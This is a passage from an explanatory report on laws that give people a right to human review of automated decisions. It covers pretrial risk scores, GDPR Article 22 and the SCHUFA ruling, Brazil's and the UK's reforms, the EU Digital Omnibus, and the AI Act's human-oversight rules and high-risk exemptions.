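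Judges also have more reason to override a low risk score than a high one. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then hurts somebody, but it rarely hears about a person who stayed in jail and would have been harmless. Judges are therefore likely to override low scores more readily, which would make human review least helpful to people whom the tool wrongly rates as dangerous.

### The reversal of 2020

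The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit organisation, had promoted risk assessment for years as an alternative to cash bail. In February 2020 it withdrew its support, saying that the tools could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system. Its main reason was that the tools rely on data shaped by racial inequality in policing and the courts, and it did not argue that they predicted badly.

California's voters rejected SB 10 that November, with 56% voting against it. The bail industry, which the bill would have put out of business, had forced a referendum before the bill took effect. Some civil rights groups also opposed the bill because they feared that algorithms would discriminate and that judges would gain too much power to detain people. The result is weak evidence of public distrust of algorithms, since a voter could have opposed the bill simply to keep cash bail.

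Another California law, *SB36*, which the Legislature passed in 2019, survived. It aims for independent evaluation of any pretrial tool. Agencies that use one must test it at least every three years for accuracy and for bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and must publish how it weights each item. A 2019 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required regular validation across racial groups and genders, which the 2011 definition had left out.

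### Current rules

Despite the criticism of risk scores, Kentucky and New Jersey courts still used the Public Safety Assessment in 2025, and federal prisons still used PATTERN. The rules for these scores differ widely between states.

Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023 but still lets judges consult a regularly validated risk assessment tool. A score cannot be the only reason for keeping someone in jail. The defence must receive the scoring system and may challenge the tool's validity. Defendants can therefore contest a score more fully than under *Loomis*. A lawyer with enough time and expertise to find the problem can show the judge, for example, that the tool overweights an old arrest.

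Texas decided in 2021 not to give its judges risk scores. Before setting bail, a judge must consider a computerised report on the defendant's criminal history, which by law may not include a risk rating or recommend a bail amount. Judges have to weigh the facts themselves, so they cannot defer to a score, but they also lose any improvement in prediction that a well-tested tool could bring.

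## 2018–2026: Brazil, the UK and the EU reconsider the right to human review

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, its Article 22 replaced the 1995 Directive's rule on automated decisions. That August, Brazil passed a data protection law with a similar right to have a person review such decisions. Brazil has since dropped the requirement that the reviewer be a person, the UK has loosened the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU, and EU governments have been negotiating a smaller change.

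### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This expressly includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. The 1995 rule applied only to evaluations of personal aspects, so Article 22 more clearly covers a program that calculates a pension from someone's income and assets.

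There are three exceptions. A program may decide alone if:

1. the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests; or
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

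The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which rules out most employers and so partly meets the Commission's 1992 worry about job-seekers.

The contract exception has caused more difficulty because of the word "necessary". Under the EU guidelines of 2018, an automated decision is not necessary if an effective, less intrusive method exists. A bank that employs loan officers arguably has such a method. But the guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need a program to sift them.

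It was also unclear whether people had to invoke the right. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), read Article 22 as a broad opt-out, while the guidelines treated it as a prohibition that applied even if nobody objected. The EU's Court of Justice adopted the guidelines' interpretation in 2023.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It said that it only gave lenders information and that they made the decisions.

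If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to her, because the agency had made no decision and the lender did not know how the formula worked. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

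The ruling partly closes the gap that the word "solely" had left in the law since 1995. Article 22 now applies even if a loan officer reads the file but defers to the agency's score, because the score itself counts as the decision.

The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a cut-off, while another looks at their income and refuses 60%. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, but the second might not. The same score could therefore count as a decision under Article 22 at the first bank but not at the second, and the agency may not know how each bank uses it.

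The judges wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection and did not find that SCHUFA's scores were inaccurate. In February 2025 the same court ruled in favour of an Austrian who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the program used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to know. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his secret COMPAS score, had no comparable right.

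### Brazil removes the natural person

Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 data protection law let people request a review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affected their interests. These explicitly included decisions that profiled them as workers, consumers or borrowers. Unlike the GDPR, the law did not prohibit solely automated decisions by default, so an organization could automate a decision and have a person review it only on request.

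In December 2018 President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Its main purpose was to create a data protection authority, but it also deleted the words "by a natural person". Congress restored human review in 2019 when it turned the decree into a permanent law. This version was more flexible because the new authority would regulate the reviews and consider an organisation's type and size or the volume of data it processed.

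President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restored clause in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. In his official message, he argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also predicted that lenders would find it harder to assess risk, that consumers would get less credit on worse terms, and that there would be harmful effects on inflation and monetary policy.

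The message objected on grounds of innovation and cost, and did not claim that computers were neutral or more accurate than people. It gave no figures for the cost of human review or the expected fall in lending. The duty Congress had passed was also less rigid than the one the message objected to, because the data protection authority could have set lighter rules for start-ups.

Brazilians can still request a review, but a company may use software to carry it out. Suppose a program refuses a loan because it has recorded a monthly income of R$5,000 as R$500. Correcting the figure and running the program again would fix this. But if the program refuses anyone who has changed jobs in the past year, a second run will still refuse a nurse who moved to a better-paid job. A human reviewer with the power to change the outcome could make an exception.

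The law does let the data protection authority audit a program for discrimination if a company cites trade secrecy and refuses to explain its criteria. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would restore a right to human review for high-risk systems.

### From TIGRR to the 2025 Act

In 2021 the British government asked three Conservative MPs, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, to find regulations that were holding businesses back. Their Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (TIGRR) recommended removing Article 22 from British law. TIGRR called the article "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations that wanted to automate routine work, the New Statesman reported that October. It also argued that human review was unnecessary because some AI systems made better decisions than people.

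This second argument is about accuracy, and Meehl's comparisons of formulas with professionals give it some support. But TIGRR wanted to remove the right for every system, and the better decisions of some systems are a reason to exempt only those, after testing them. The relevant test would also compare the program alone with the program plus a reviewer, since a reviewer who is less accurate on average may still catch some of the program's mistakes.

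In its consultation *Data: a new direction*, the government then asked whether to remove Article 22. It suggested that as automated decisions became more common, keeping staff available to review them might become impracticable or disproportionate. BCS, the professional body for IT, opposed removing the right to human review. Sam de Silva, who chaired its group of law specialists, thought the right might belong outside data protection law, because software can make a life-changing decision about someone without using their personal data (New Statesman).

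Most respondents opposed removal, and in June 2022 the government dropped the idea. It decided instead to turn Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to certain safeguards. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have done this, but it failed when the 2024 general election was called. The new Labour government put similar provisions into another bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

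Ministers promoted the 2025 Act mainly as a way to improve public services and the economy, and estimated that the whole package would be worth £10 billion over ten years. TIGRR's claim that AI makes better decisions was no longer central to their case, so the change in the law rests more on arguments about growth and efficiency than on a belief in machine objectivity.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four articles. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the privacy lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

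Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The rules still cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Article 22B restricts two kinds of solely automated decision. An organisation may make one using sensitive data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also may not make a solely automated decision if it processes the data for a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose on a list that Parliament has approved in advance.

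The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give people information about solely automated decisions concerning them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that specify whether certain cases have meaningful human involvement or that add to the safeguards. A minister could therefore strengthen the test by requiring a reviewer to read the whole file, or weaken it by deciding that a brief check is enough.

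The same section of the Act has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision doesn't count if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the case.

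### One loan refusal under the old and new rules

Suppose Priya applies online for a £5,000 loan. The lender's program refuses her within seconds because her file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to a previous tenant of her flat. No employee sees the application.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Can the program refuse her alone? | Only under the contract, law or consent exception | Yes, unless one of the restrictions in Article 22B applies |
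| What if the lender has loan officers who could decide? | The contract exception may not apply | It makes no difference |
| What can she ask for after the refusal? | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the refusal | The same, and the lender must also have measures to inform her about the decision |

Under either set of rules, if Priya complains, an employee may see that the debt is not hers and approve the loan. But the lender no longer has to justify leaving the decision to a program. Under the old rules, she could have argued that the automated refusal was itself unlawful, and that risk gave the lender a reason to have someone check doubtful cases before refusing them.

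Priya will complain only if she suspects a mistake, so it matters what the lender tells her. She could spot the error at once if the lender mentioned the unpaid debt, but a message that her application "did not meet our criteria" would give her little reason to suspect one.

Article 22C entitles her to "human intervention" but doesn't repeat the word "meaningful", which the Act does use for police reconsidering a decision. A lender might therefore argue that a brief look by a junior employee is enough. A court could reject that argument because a safeguard that cannot change anything would be pointless, and ministers could settle the question through regulations.

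### The regulator's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the new articles. The guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision, so it would cover Priya's case.

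Under the draft, human involvement is meaningful if a trained person with the authority to change the outcome considers the relevant data and reviews the decision before it takes effect. If an organisation reviews only a sample of decisions, the rest are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

For example, a clocking-in system may flag an employee who is often late. If a manager reviews the records and then decides to issue a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the person did, which would help show whether they read the file or merely clicked "approve".

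These requirements are stricter than the statute's wording, but they still concern the conditions under which people work. An employee who meets all of them may still defer to the computer, as Skitka's students often did even when told to check.

The draft guidance defines "decision" narrowly, excluding systems that apply a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This exclusion resembles the idea of a rule-bound decision, and it could cause problems for official penalties. An automatic £100 fine for a late tax return applies a simple rule, but the guidance also lists issuing a fine as a decision with legal effects.

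The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates the effects of the guidance separately from those of the Act. The ICO expects the benefits to outweigh the costs, mainly because clearer rules should prevent harm and save organisations legal fees. It says organisations adopt automated decisions for speed, scale and consistency, but it does not assume the results are neutral and lists errors and bias among the risks.

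In the surveys it cites, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large firms. Many others use software to support decisions but keep a person involved. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its output and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not show how many mistakes the checks catch. Among UK adults, 91% were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

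The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator planned to publish a revised impact assessment with the final guidance.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on matters including human oversight and independent checks.

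Burnham was mainly concerned about human control of AI systems as a whole. A government could keep that control and still let programs refuse loans, so his call does not contradict the 2025 Act. But "human oversight" can mean either being able to shut down a dangerous system or having a person read an individual loan application. The compact would have to define the term before anyone could tell whether Articles 22A to 22D satisfy it.

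### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have allowed significant decisions to be solely automated "only where" they met one of the existing exceptions. More importantly, a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a human could have made it.

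A bank with loan officers could then have relied on the contract exception without showing that it needed a program to make the decision. Applicants would have kept the right to obtain human intervention and contest a refusal. The proposal was still narrower than the British reform, which allows most automated decisions without requiring that an exception apply.

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, reproduced the Commission's explanation of the change in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The stated aim was "greater legal certainty". If several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation was to choose the less intrusive one. The Commission does not claim in this explanation that programs are neutral or more accurate.

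The main argument for the package as a whole was that it would save money. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package's promoters expected savings of €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers many changes, including changes to cookie rules, so it is weak evidence of what the change to Article 22 would save. The Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026).

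The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in February 2026 with *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They called for clarifications to make the changes to Article 22 "meaningful and legally sound", but objected much more strongly to the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, was more hostile and criticised the proposal for making automated decisions easier.

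The Council's draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* because the Commission's wording might have made it easier to justify automated decisions in contracts. But the Council's draft of 21 May brought back part of the idea (Council of the EU, 2026).

| Text | Basic rule | Does it matter that a human could decide? |
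|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force since 2018 | Right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Text does not say; the 2018 guidelines suggest that it can |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions allowed only under an exception | No |
| Council, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
| Council, May 2026 | Right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | No, but only according to a recital |

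A recital explains a law's purpose and can guide judges, but is not binding. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets that the Council moved the point about contracts to a recital. He considers that point the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He also objects that the May draft asks the European Data Protection Board to write guidelines on profiling decisions, because he thinks the Board already interprets the GDPR too strictly.

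The Commission's basic rule and the Council's may differ little in practice. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the "right not to be subject" has worked as a prohibition with exceptions, which is also what the Commission's wording describes. The treatment of contracts matters more because it determines how often a lender can use an exception.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would simplify the rules while maintaining high standards of privacy. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, where members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy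 (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026). Article 22 was therefore still unchanged in early December 2026.

### A human decision or a well-calibrated machine?

Reformers in Brazil and Britain mostly argued that human review costs too much. Huq, an American law professor, questions whether people should have a general right to it in the first place. He considers four possible justifications:

- humans might decide more accurately;
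- people may have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and receiving reasons;
- the state may owe everyone a reasoned and individual judgement;
- machine decisions may harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a right to a human decision in every case. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it seems, because people design the program and choose its data. The dispute is therefore about *when* a human should be involved.

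Huq would limit machine decisions to what the technology can do. Prediction programs need many similar cases and enough records of past outcomes. This requirement rules out much of what courts decide at trial, but not decisions about welfare, hiring and bail. For those decisions, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. If a program gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, about 100 should default. Huq wants his proposed right to also address privacy, discrimination and fair procedure.

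One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had used a machine-learning tool to decide where to dig for dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to using human judgement to choose where to dig in 2018, and it found defective pipes far less often. The case shows that insisting on human judgement can harm the people it is meant to protect. It applies less well to decisions about loans or welfare, where the person affected may have information that the program lacks.

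Suppose a lender's program refuses 10,000 people a year, 300 of them wrongly. An audit finds a fault, and correcting it prevents 100 of the wrong refusals. If only 30 of the 300 would have asked for human review, and reviewers would have corrected 20 of those cases, the audit helps five times as many people as human review would, including people who would never have complained. But the improved program still wrongly refuses 200 people, and calibration alone gives them no way to get their own cases corrected.

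In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend a right to contest automated decisions on the grounds that it respects people's dignity and autonomy as well as correcting errors. Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody would have found the mistake if one conscientious person had not looked into the result. A program with an excellent overall record could still make that mistake.

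The argument from dignity applies even when a program makes no errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike a judge, a program could never become a defendant. This is a serious reason to keep humans in charge of criminal sentencing, but it is less persuasive for small loans, where few applicants would prefer a wrong refusal from a person to a correct approval from a program.

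The two rights would complement each other. Testing a program would leave fewer mistakes for reviewers to find, and complaints would reveal faults the tests missed. The laws discussed here mostly provide the second right. Neither Article 22 nor Articles 22A to 22D require a lender to measure how often its program wrongly refuses people or how often its reviewers correct those refusals.

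## 2021–2026: The EU AI Act and its exemptions from high-risk rules

The GDPR gives rights to people who face an automated decision. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead regulates AI systems as products, so its duties begin before a system has affected anyone. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems, so a developer who keeps a system out of that class does not have to design it for human oversight.

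An AI system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including employment, credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 6(3) contains an exemption for systems intended for these uses.

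### What Article 14 requires

The Act calls the developer of a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
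2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
5. stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The reference to automation bias was in the Commission's first draft in 2021. It continues the Commission's 1992 warning about computer results that seem objective, this time as part of the law. But the duty is only to help people "remain aware" of the bias, and Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness prevents only some of the errors. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many of a system's mistakes its overseers catch.

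### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. An airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo does not count, but one that also checks the face against a criminal database does, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

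Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker approves 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%. But if both are misled by the same resemblances, the figure could stay close to 20%.

The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where a second check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The Council of the EU added this exception to the 2021 proposal in 2022. Police and border authorities are among the main users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

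The Act's preamble justifies the exception only by "the specificities" of these areas. It does not claim that police systems make fewer mistakes, so workload and speed are more likely reasons for the exception than a belief in machine objectivity. The police still may not rely "solely" on a match for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, but the word "solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 22 of the GDPR.

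### How the exemption developed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no exemption like Article 6(3). Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however small its role.

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. The Council wanted to avoid regulating systems that were unlikely to do serious harm, and it gave document management and translation for informational purposes as examples. The proposal's preamble added that profiling would not typically count as accessory.

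Under the European Parliament's June 2023 version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, taking into account how severe, likely and lasting the harm would be. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify a public authority, which had three months to object. The provider could start selling the system in the meantime but could be fined if it was wrong.

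The two tests can give different results. A program that helps choose between candidates for a one-day job materially influences the decision, though the harm from a mistake may be small. A program that translates an asylum seeker's letter may formally have only an accessory role, but a mistranslation could be disastrous.

In the autumn of 2023, negotiators replaced both general tests with a list of specific tasks. That October, the news site Euractiv reported on an opinion in which Parliament's legal office said the list would give providers too much freedom to decide whether their own systems were high-risk, create legal uncertainty and work against the Act's purpose. The negotiators kept the list and reached a deal in December.

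| Text | Which listed systems are exempt | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | None | Not applicable |
| Council, 2022 | Those with "purely accessory" output that is unlikely to cause significant risk | No authority in advance, but the Commission would define the circumstances |
| Parliament, 2023 | Those that pose no significant risk | An authority, with three months to object |
| Final Act, 2024 | Those that meet one of four conditions and do no profiling | The provider, though an authority can intervene later |

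The final Act adopts Parliament's language of significant risk, but whether a system is exempt depends mostly on the role its output plays in the decision, which was the Council's idea. The Act also drops Parliament's notification procedure.

### The four conditions

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies for this exemption if its task meets any one of four conditions. *Recital 53* of the Act's preamble, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples and reasons for each condition.

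| Condition | Example | Reason for expecting little risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories, or finding duplicate applications | The task is too limited to do much harm |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Giving a finished draft a more professional tone | The program only adds a layer to what a person has done |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them | Checking whether a teacher has strayed from their usual grading pattern | A person has already made the assessment, and the program may not change it without proper human review |
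| Preparatory task | Indexing or searching files, or translating initial documents | The output has very little effect on the assessment that follows |

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines do not bind the courts. In them, the Commission interprets the exemption's conditions narrowly because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights.

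"Improving" finished work, for example, does not include changing its conclusion. A program may point out that a benefits decision contradicts itself, but producing a substantially different decision goes beyond improvement. An improvement also cannot alter anyone's rights or economic position.

A program that detects unusual decisions may have more influence. It can flag to a school that a teacher's mark for one essay is far above the usual pattern and explain the discrepancy, but it may not propose a new mark. Before anyone changes the mark, a person must complete a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that also considers what the teacher took into account.

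For preparatory tasks, the guidelines distinguish general information from advice about a particular case. A program may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance, but if it recommends refusing a claimant, the task is no longer preparatory, even though the official makes the final decision.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for exemption. In one of the Commission's examples, a program compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns, which could qualify for the exemption, but the program is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling requires some prediction or judgement about the person.

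The Commission also takes the view that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to approve a system's output, although human involvement can help to show that a task is narrow or preparatory. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidelines as "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption". This is an important difference from Article 22 of the GDPR.

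### Sorting job applications

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for one job and uses software that works in two stages. The first sorts the uploaded files into CVs, cover letters and certificates. The second predicts how well each applicant would do the job and ranks them. A recruiter then reads the CVs of the top 100 applicants and chooses ten people to interview.

On its own, the first stage would probably be exempt as a narrow procedural task. The second stage is high-risk because it profiles the applicants and because its ranking materially influences who gets an interview. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for providers, classifies such ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them.

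The recruiter sees only 5% of the applicants, though a vendor might call the ranking preparatory because a person still assesses candidates afterwards. If 60 of the applicants would be excellent and the program puts 40 of them in the top 100, even a perfectly attentive recruiter with no automation bias cannot find the other 20.

The Commission recognises this problem in its example of a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. An employer may exclude the "high risk" applicants before anyone reads their files. The Commission notes that human review is formally part of the process, but that in practice the tool's labels heavily influence who advances.

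Comparing similar tools makes the boundary clearer. The classifications below follow the Commission's examples, except that its example of "useful" and "less useful" labels is about visa files.

| What the software does | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Does not assess the applicants |
| Confirms that a lawyer is on the official register | Exempt | Gives a factual answer, and staff follow up any problem |
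| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Plays no part in selection |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | Makes a value judgement |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them | High-risk | Influences who gets an interview |

Mistakes by an exempt tool can still determine which applicants a recruiter sees. If the document sorter files 1% of the CVs as certificates, twenty applicants get no score and the recruiter never sees their CVs. Similarly, if the program fails to record a nurse's licence in a searchable database, a recruiter who searches for licensed nurses will not find that applicant.

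The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem by treating components that together influence a decision about a person as one system. The provider in the example therefore cannot claim an exemption for the document sorter while it feeds the ranking program, and the high-risk rules cover both stages. Treating them as one system also stops a provider from dividing a ranking tool into small pieces that each look harmless.

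But another company might sell the same document sorter on its own to an employer whose staff read every file in the CV folder. The sorter would then be exempt, although it would lose the same 20 applicants. The exemption depends on what the provider intends the program to do, and the provider does not have to show how often the program gets it wrong.

Some software that excludes job applicants is outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and its preamble leaves out programs that only carry out rules people have written. A filter that rejects everyone with less than five years' experience may therefore not be covered. Yet the Commission treats an AI tool as high-risk if it searches online profiles and draws up a shortlist using the recruiter's own criteria, such as years of experience, even though both tools can exclude an applicant for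 the same reason. Australia's Robodebt program, which divided annual income by 26, would probably have been outside the Act too. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect people in such cases, because it is not limited to AI.

### Providers assess themselves

A provider can claim the exemption without any authority's approval. It must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, but it does not have to include a test result. According to the guidelines, the document should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls within a listed use, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling.

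The provider also largely defines the purpose that determines the classification. The European Commission tries to limit this freedom by looking at everything the provider tells customers. If a company's terms of service forbid using its chatbot for hiring, but its website shows a recruiter using it to rank CVs, the ban would not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class. If the provider's materials are consistent but an employer uses an exempt document sorter to rank applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties.

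National authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules. They can do this only if they know the system exists, so the 2024 Act required providers to register exempt systems in an EU database.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), a companion to the proposal to amend the GDPR, proposed abolishing this registration duty. The Commission said this would reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. It estimated that the whole AI proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

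The argument for abolition depends on providers classifying their systems correctly. If they do, registering a harmless document sorter is mostly paperwork. But the register is most useful when a provider is wrong, because without it an authority might learn of the mistake only after a complaint.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the duty to register. Their amending regulation of 8 July, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To save costs, however, it removed two of the nine items that providers had to enter: the list of countries where the system is available and a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk.

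The entry must still name the condition the provider relies on. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that the provider of a recruitment tool claims it performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment, so the change weakens public scrutiny more than official supervision.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The July regulation also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. For the uses listed in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. Nothing in the regulation suggests that lawmakers had come to trust AI more.

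The delay matters even after 2027 because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the regulation, this exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. If a company first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

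For some years, this transitional rule may therefore exempt more influential systems than Article 6(3) does. It covers tools that profile and rank people, which Article 6(3) never exempts. It also gives providers a reason to bring products to market before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, including some that might make the products easier to oversee.

### Neutral machines, low stakes or a human who will correct errors?

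The rule on profiling is the best evidence that the exemption does not rest on a belief in neutral machines. Someone with that belief would be most willing to trust a formula that scores everyone in the same way, yet such a formula can never be exempt. The exemption does not depend on measured accuracy either. In 1976 the US Congress gave statistically tested credit scores a privilege that loan officers did not have, but under the AI Act, a provider whose ranking tool had outperformed experienced recruiters in every test would still have to design it for human oversight.

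Lawmakers justified the exemption for procedural tasks in the preamble by stating that such tasks are "of such narrow and limited nature that they pose only limited risks", even in a sensitive area. They expected the program to have little influence on the decision. The stakes for the person can still be high, since a job or an asylum claim matters just as much when a program only files the documents.

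For the other three conditions, that expectation depends partly on people who have already drafted the document or graded the essay, or who will assess the case once the program has prepared the file. But lawmakers did not trust every later check to correct errors. The exemption for detecting unusual decisions requires "proper human review", and the Commission's examples include systems where human oversight exists formally but changes little, such as a ride-hailing company whose algorithm sets drivers' pay and whose appeals process rarely alters the result.

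The Council's "purely accessory" wording relied more on the final decision-maker. Under it, a provider could have argued that any score was accessory as long as an official was free to reject it. That argument is much harder to make under the final conditions and the Commission's narrow interpretation.

Lawmakers came closest to assuming machine objectivity in how they treated clerical work. Their examples suggest that filing, indexing and translation leave the substance of a case unchanged, which is true only if the program does them correctly. Suppose a program translates an asylum seeker's letter and turns "my brother-in-law was arrested" into "my brother was arrested". At the interview the applicant says he has no brother, and the official, who cannot read the original, concludes that he is lying. The official's review does not correct the error and may make it more damaging.

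This is still only weak evidence that lawmakers thought computers were neutral. Human translators and filing clerks make such mistakes too, and the law rarely requires a second person to check their work. Lawmakers may have regarded these programs as ordinary office equipment.

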